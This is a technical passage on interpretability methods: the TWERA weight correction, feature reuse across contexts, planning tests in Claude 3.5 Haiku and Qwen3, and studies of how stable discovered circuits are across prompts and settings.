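$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation on each token. Tokens on which the target is barely active count for little, which is useful because weak activations are often polysemantic.

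Suppose four features have virtual weights to the same target, with these invented values:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Source's weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related concept, often active with the target | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated concept, never active with the target | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Very active on most text | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Switches the target off whenever it is active | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

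For the first two features, the correction removes the large but irrelevant weight of 1.2 and keeps the smaller one that matters, as intended. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of them made sense, and both the frisbee feature and the other game-name feature stayed on the list.

The very active feature now ranks highest, although its virtual weight is almost zero. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their data, where many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which features tend to be active together, and two features can be active together without either affecting the other. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the result depends on the texts used to measure co-activation, which makes TWERA a less reliable way to read the weights.

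The most serious omission is inhibition, a weakness TWERA shares with other filters based on co-activation. In the table, the feature that switches the target off has the strongest effect of the four, but its TWERA is zero. TWERA also understates weaker inhibition, because the average gives the least weight to the tokens on which a source lowers the target most.

TWERA also leaves out everything that attention heads carry between positions. In the DAG graph, for instance, the connections from the word features to the letter features would be missing.

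Another remedy is to study only the features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeping those active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. They also published the weights among 2,931 features prominent on such sums in the 18-layer model. Those 2,931 features form about 4 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion in the full dictionary of 10 million features.

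Most of the remaining connections made sense given which sums activated the features at each end. Together they formed a more general version of the 36 + 59 graph, which supports a claim about two-digit addition much better than a single graph does. However, the weights belong to the transcoder, so the claim still needs to be tested with interventions on the original model.

### Following a feature into other contexts

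A researcher can also start with a feature from one graph and look for other texts where it has the same function. Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for adding 6 and 9 is active on astronomical tables and academic citations as well as on written sums. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 features with features for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

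This is good evidence that the model reuses the same step outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognised that a citation called for addition.

They also compared graphs for prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing the pruned graphs alone would have understated how many of these features the three prompts share.

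An intervention supported the idea of a shared mechanism. The researchers suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The researchers had to add the synonym features at about four times their normal strength to change the answer, but this threshold was similar across languages.

### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

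The broad claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, for example, starts with a single graph. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could improvise such a line, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write towards it. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit", they found important parts of the graph on the newline token, before the second line had begun, although they had expected improvisation. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then promoted other features, at the end of the second line, that make the model say "rabbit".

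At the newline, the researchers then suppressed the features for both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem, which changed the probabilities for the last word. The same intervention at any other token had no effect, so the features' position matters as well as their meaning.

They also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a word that suited "habit". This suggests that the planned ending shapes the words before it.

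To test whether the result held more widely, Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. This shows that the model can usually follow a plan that researchers insert, but not how often it makes such plans itself. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the dictionary has no features for some of the planned words.

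The 70% figure also depends only on the last word, whether or not the rest of the line prepares for it. In one published success, pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", and the earlier words clearly prepare for "rabbit". In another, the subject of the poem "tried to be helpful and green", where almost nothing prepares for "green".

### Two conditions for calling something planning

Hanna and Ameisen set out conditions that separate these cases. A model plans, on their definition, only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets both of the following:

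- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit.

Many earlier studies trained probes to predict a model's future words from its activations and treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass such a test without planning. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

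Even a causal test may be too weak. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from predicting "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model can predict "is" without identifying the capital.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In three short tasks, a small word has to agree with a later one that the model has not yet written:

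| Task | Example | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| "el" or "la" (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo |

All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but the two smallest chose it every time and so never got "an" right. Accuracy on "an" rose steadily in the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 80% only in the 14B model. On the second task, models below 14B could often work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so the smaller models' failures were not just due to a lack of knowledge.

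In the graphs, features for words such as "accountant" fed into features that promote "an". The researchers set these planning features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly, and raised them to five times their usual value on prompts it had got wrong. On prompts that called for "an", removing the features hurt performance and boosting them improved it greatly, including in the 4B and 8B models. On prompts that called for "a", these changes had almost no effect. Boosting random features did not help.

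The "accountant" feature might instead raise the score for "an" directly, because their vectors happen to be similar. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. The planned word therefore seems to act largely through the features that promote "an", as the graph indicates.

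The model might also be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, which would not require planning. The "is" or "are" task makes this less likely, because "is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a single word.

The model sizes differed partly in how reliably these features appeared. The smallest models seldom had any planning features active. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right, and the 14B model had many in both cases. Results on the Spanish task were weaker. The features there responded to the English word for the answer, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't help the model choose between "el" and "la".

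### Where the same models failed to plan

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 opening lines and asked them to complete the couplets. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, so it had the rhyming ability that Lindsey and colleagues had traced to planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the graphs, the larger Qwen3 models instead showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Late in that line, features that represent nearing the end of a line of poetry became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line. This brought features for the required sound into the second line, where they promoted a rhyming word.

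To test both conditions, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those for a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models often switched to the new rhyme, with an accuracy of up to about 40%, which meets the first condition. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, which might seem to meet the second.

The second condition for backward planning is that the new words suit the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the altered words had done little or nothing to prepare for it. They concluded that the models planned forwards but showed no strong backward planning.

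Without the second condition, the experiment could have been mistaken for a replication of the result for Haiku. The intervention changed both the rhyme and the words before it, and only a test of whether those words fitted the rhyme showed that the result differed from Haiku's.

The larger models may plan over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active slightly before the word appeared, such as a "say night" feature before "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer the models on 100 openings from children's stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word, but few outputs contained the word, made sense and also prepared for it. The effect was also sensitive to the steering strength.

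The evidence supports a claim only about particular tasks and model sizes. Qwen3 14B plans ahead when it writes "an" before "accountant", but shows little backward planning across a line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models have one general planning mechanism and suggest that models learn to plan separately for each common task. Their results come from a single model family, so planning may appear at different sizes in other families.

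### Circuits as statistical estimates

When researchers do combine many prompts, the result depends on which prompts they use. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. It studies an older kind of circuit than the attribution graph, one whose edges connect whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs. Researchers keep the edges with the highest average importance over a set of prompts.

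Some of the variation is in the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients, often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean.

To see how this affects the selected circuit, they used the *bootstrap*. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, so each dataset contained some prompts several times and omitted others. They found a circuit for each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

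| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. The averages aren't fully comparable, though, because Méloux and colleagues did not test paraphrases on one of their three tasks.

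The choice of settings mattered even more in some cases. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how the scores were averaged and how edges were disabled produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an index of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so a good score for reproducing the output did not identify a unique circuit.

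Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also want researchers to report how the circuit changes with the settings they choose.

### When rephrasing changes the circuit

A different way of scoring edges can reduce some of this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced one that made circuits from separate samples at least as similar as before, and often more similar.

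The circuit found for a task can differ between phrasings of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, using several templates, or sentence patterns. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in another small model.

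This result may differ from the high index for paraphrases above because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing edges, while Wu and colleagues chose edges for each prompt separately. Averaging over a mixture of phrasings could give a similar circuit each time even if no single prompt uses all of it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in unlimited ways. In one case, they applied a circuit from one prompt to another, and the model favoured singular verbs when the circuit should have encouraged plural ones. Weight-sparse models did not clearly solve the problem, because as the weights became sparser, circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped more, as did circuits for different templates of the same task.

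These studies did not test transcoder graphs, and some of the noise they found does not affect such graphs. An attribution graph's edges are exact for the local replacement model, and rebuilding the graph with the same prompt, transcoder and settings should give the same result. But this does not show that the result holds for other prompts. A published graph of one sentence about subject–verb agreement could belong to either of the two groups that Wu and colleagues found, and a reader could not tell from the graph that the other group exists.

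### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a formal guarantee that small changes to a dataset will not alter the selected circuit. Their method can be added to any procedure that selects components from a set of examples:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability $p$.
2. Find a circuit from the remaining examples.
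3. Repeat this many times, 1,000 in their experiments.
4. Keep a component if the procedure selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and exclude it if the procedure leaves it out in more than that share. Otherwise, make no decision and leave the component out of the final circuit.

The decisions that the method does make hold for any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

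$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. A changed example can affect a run only if it survives the random deletion. All $r$ changed examples are deleted with probability $p^r$, so a component's share of the votes can shift by at most $1-p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)$ is at least 0.5, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

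For their main tests on images, Anani and colleagues set $p$ to 0.6 and $\tau$ to 0.95, which guarantees stability under only one change. Deleting 90% of the examples in each run would extend the guarantee to five changes but leave much less data.

The method also produced smaller circuits. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than ordinary ones and the same 100% accuracy. In an image classifier, the circuit for crocodiles kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds, which presumably appeared in some of the photographs.

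The accuracy gains on images need more caution. On a set of difficult photographs, circuits for individual classes were right 94% of the time, compared with 7% for the full model. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that favoured that class regardless of the image would score well. A circuit that correctly classifies images the full model gets wrong also cannot be a faithful account of how the model handled those images.

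A stable result can still be wrong, since a procedure that ignored the data and always selected the same components would be perfectly stable. The method also works by varying a set of examples, so it cannot certify an attribution graph of one prompt. A researcher could apply the same voting to graphs from many prompts, probably using groups of features because feature splitting makes individual features hard to match. The guarantee would still cover only a limited number of changed prompts, so if all the prompts used one template, it would not extend to a set written in another.
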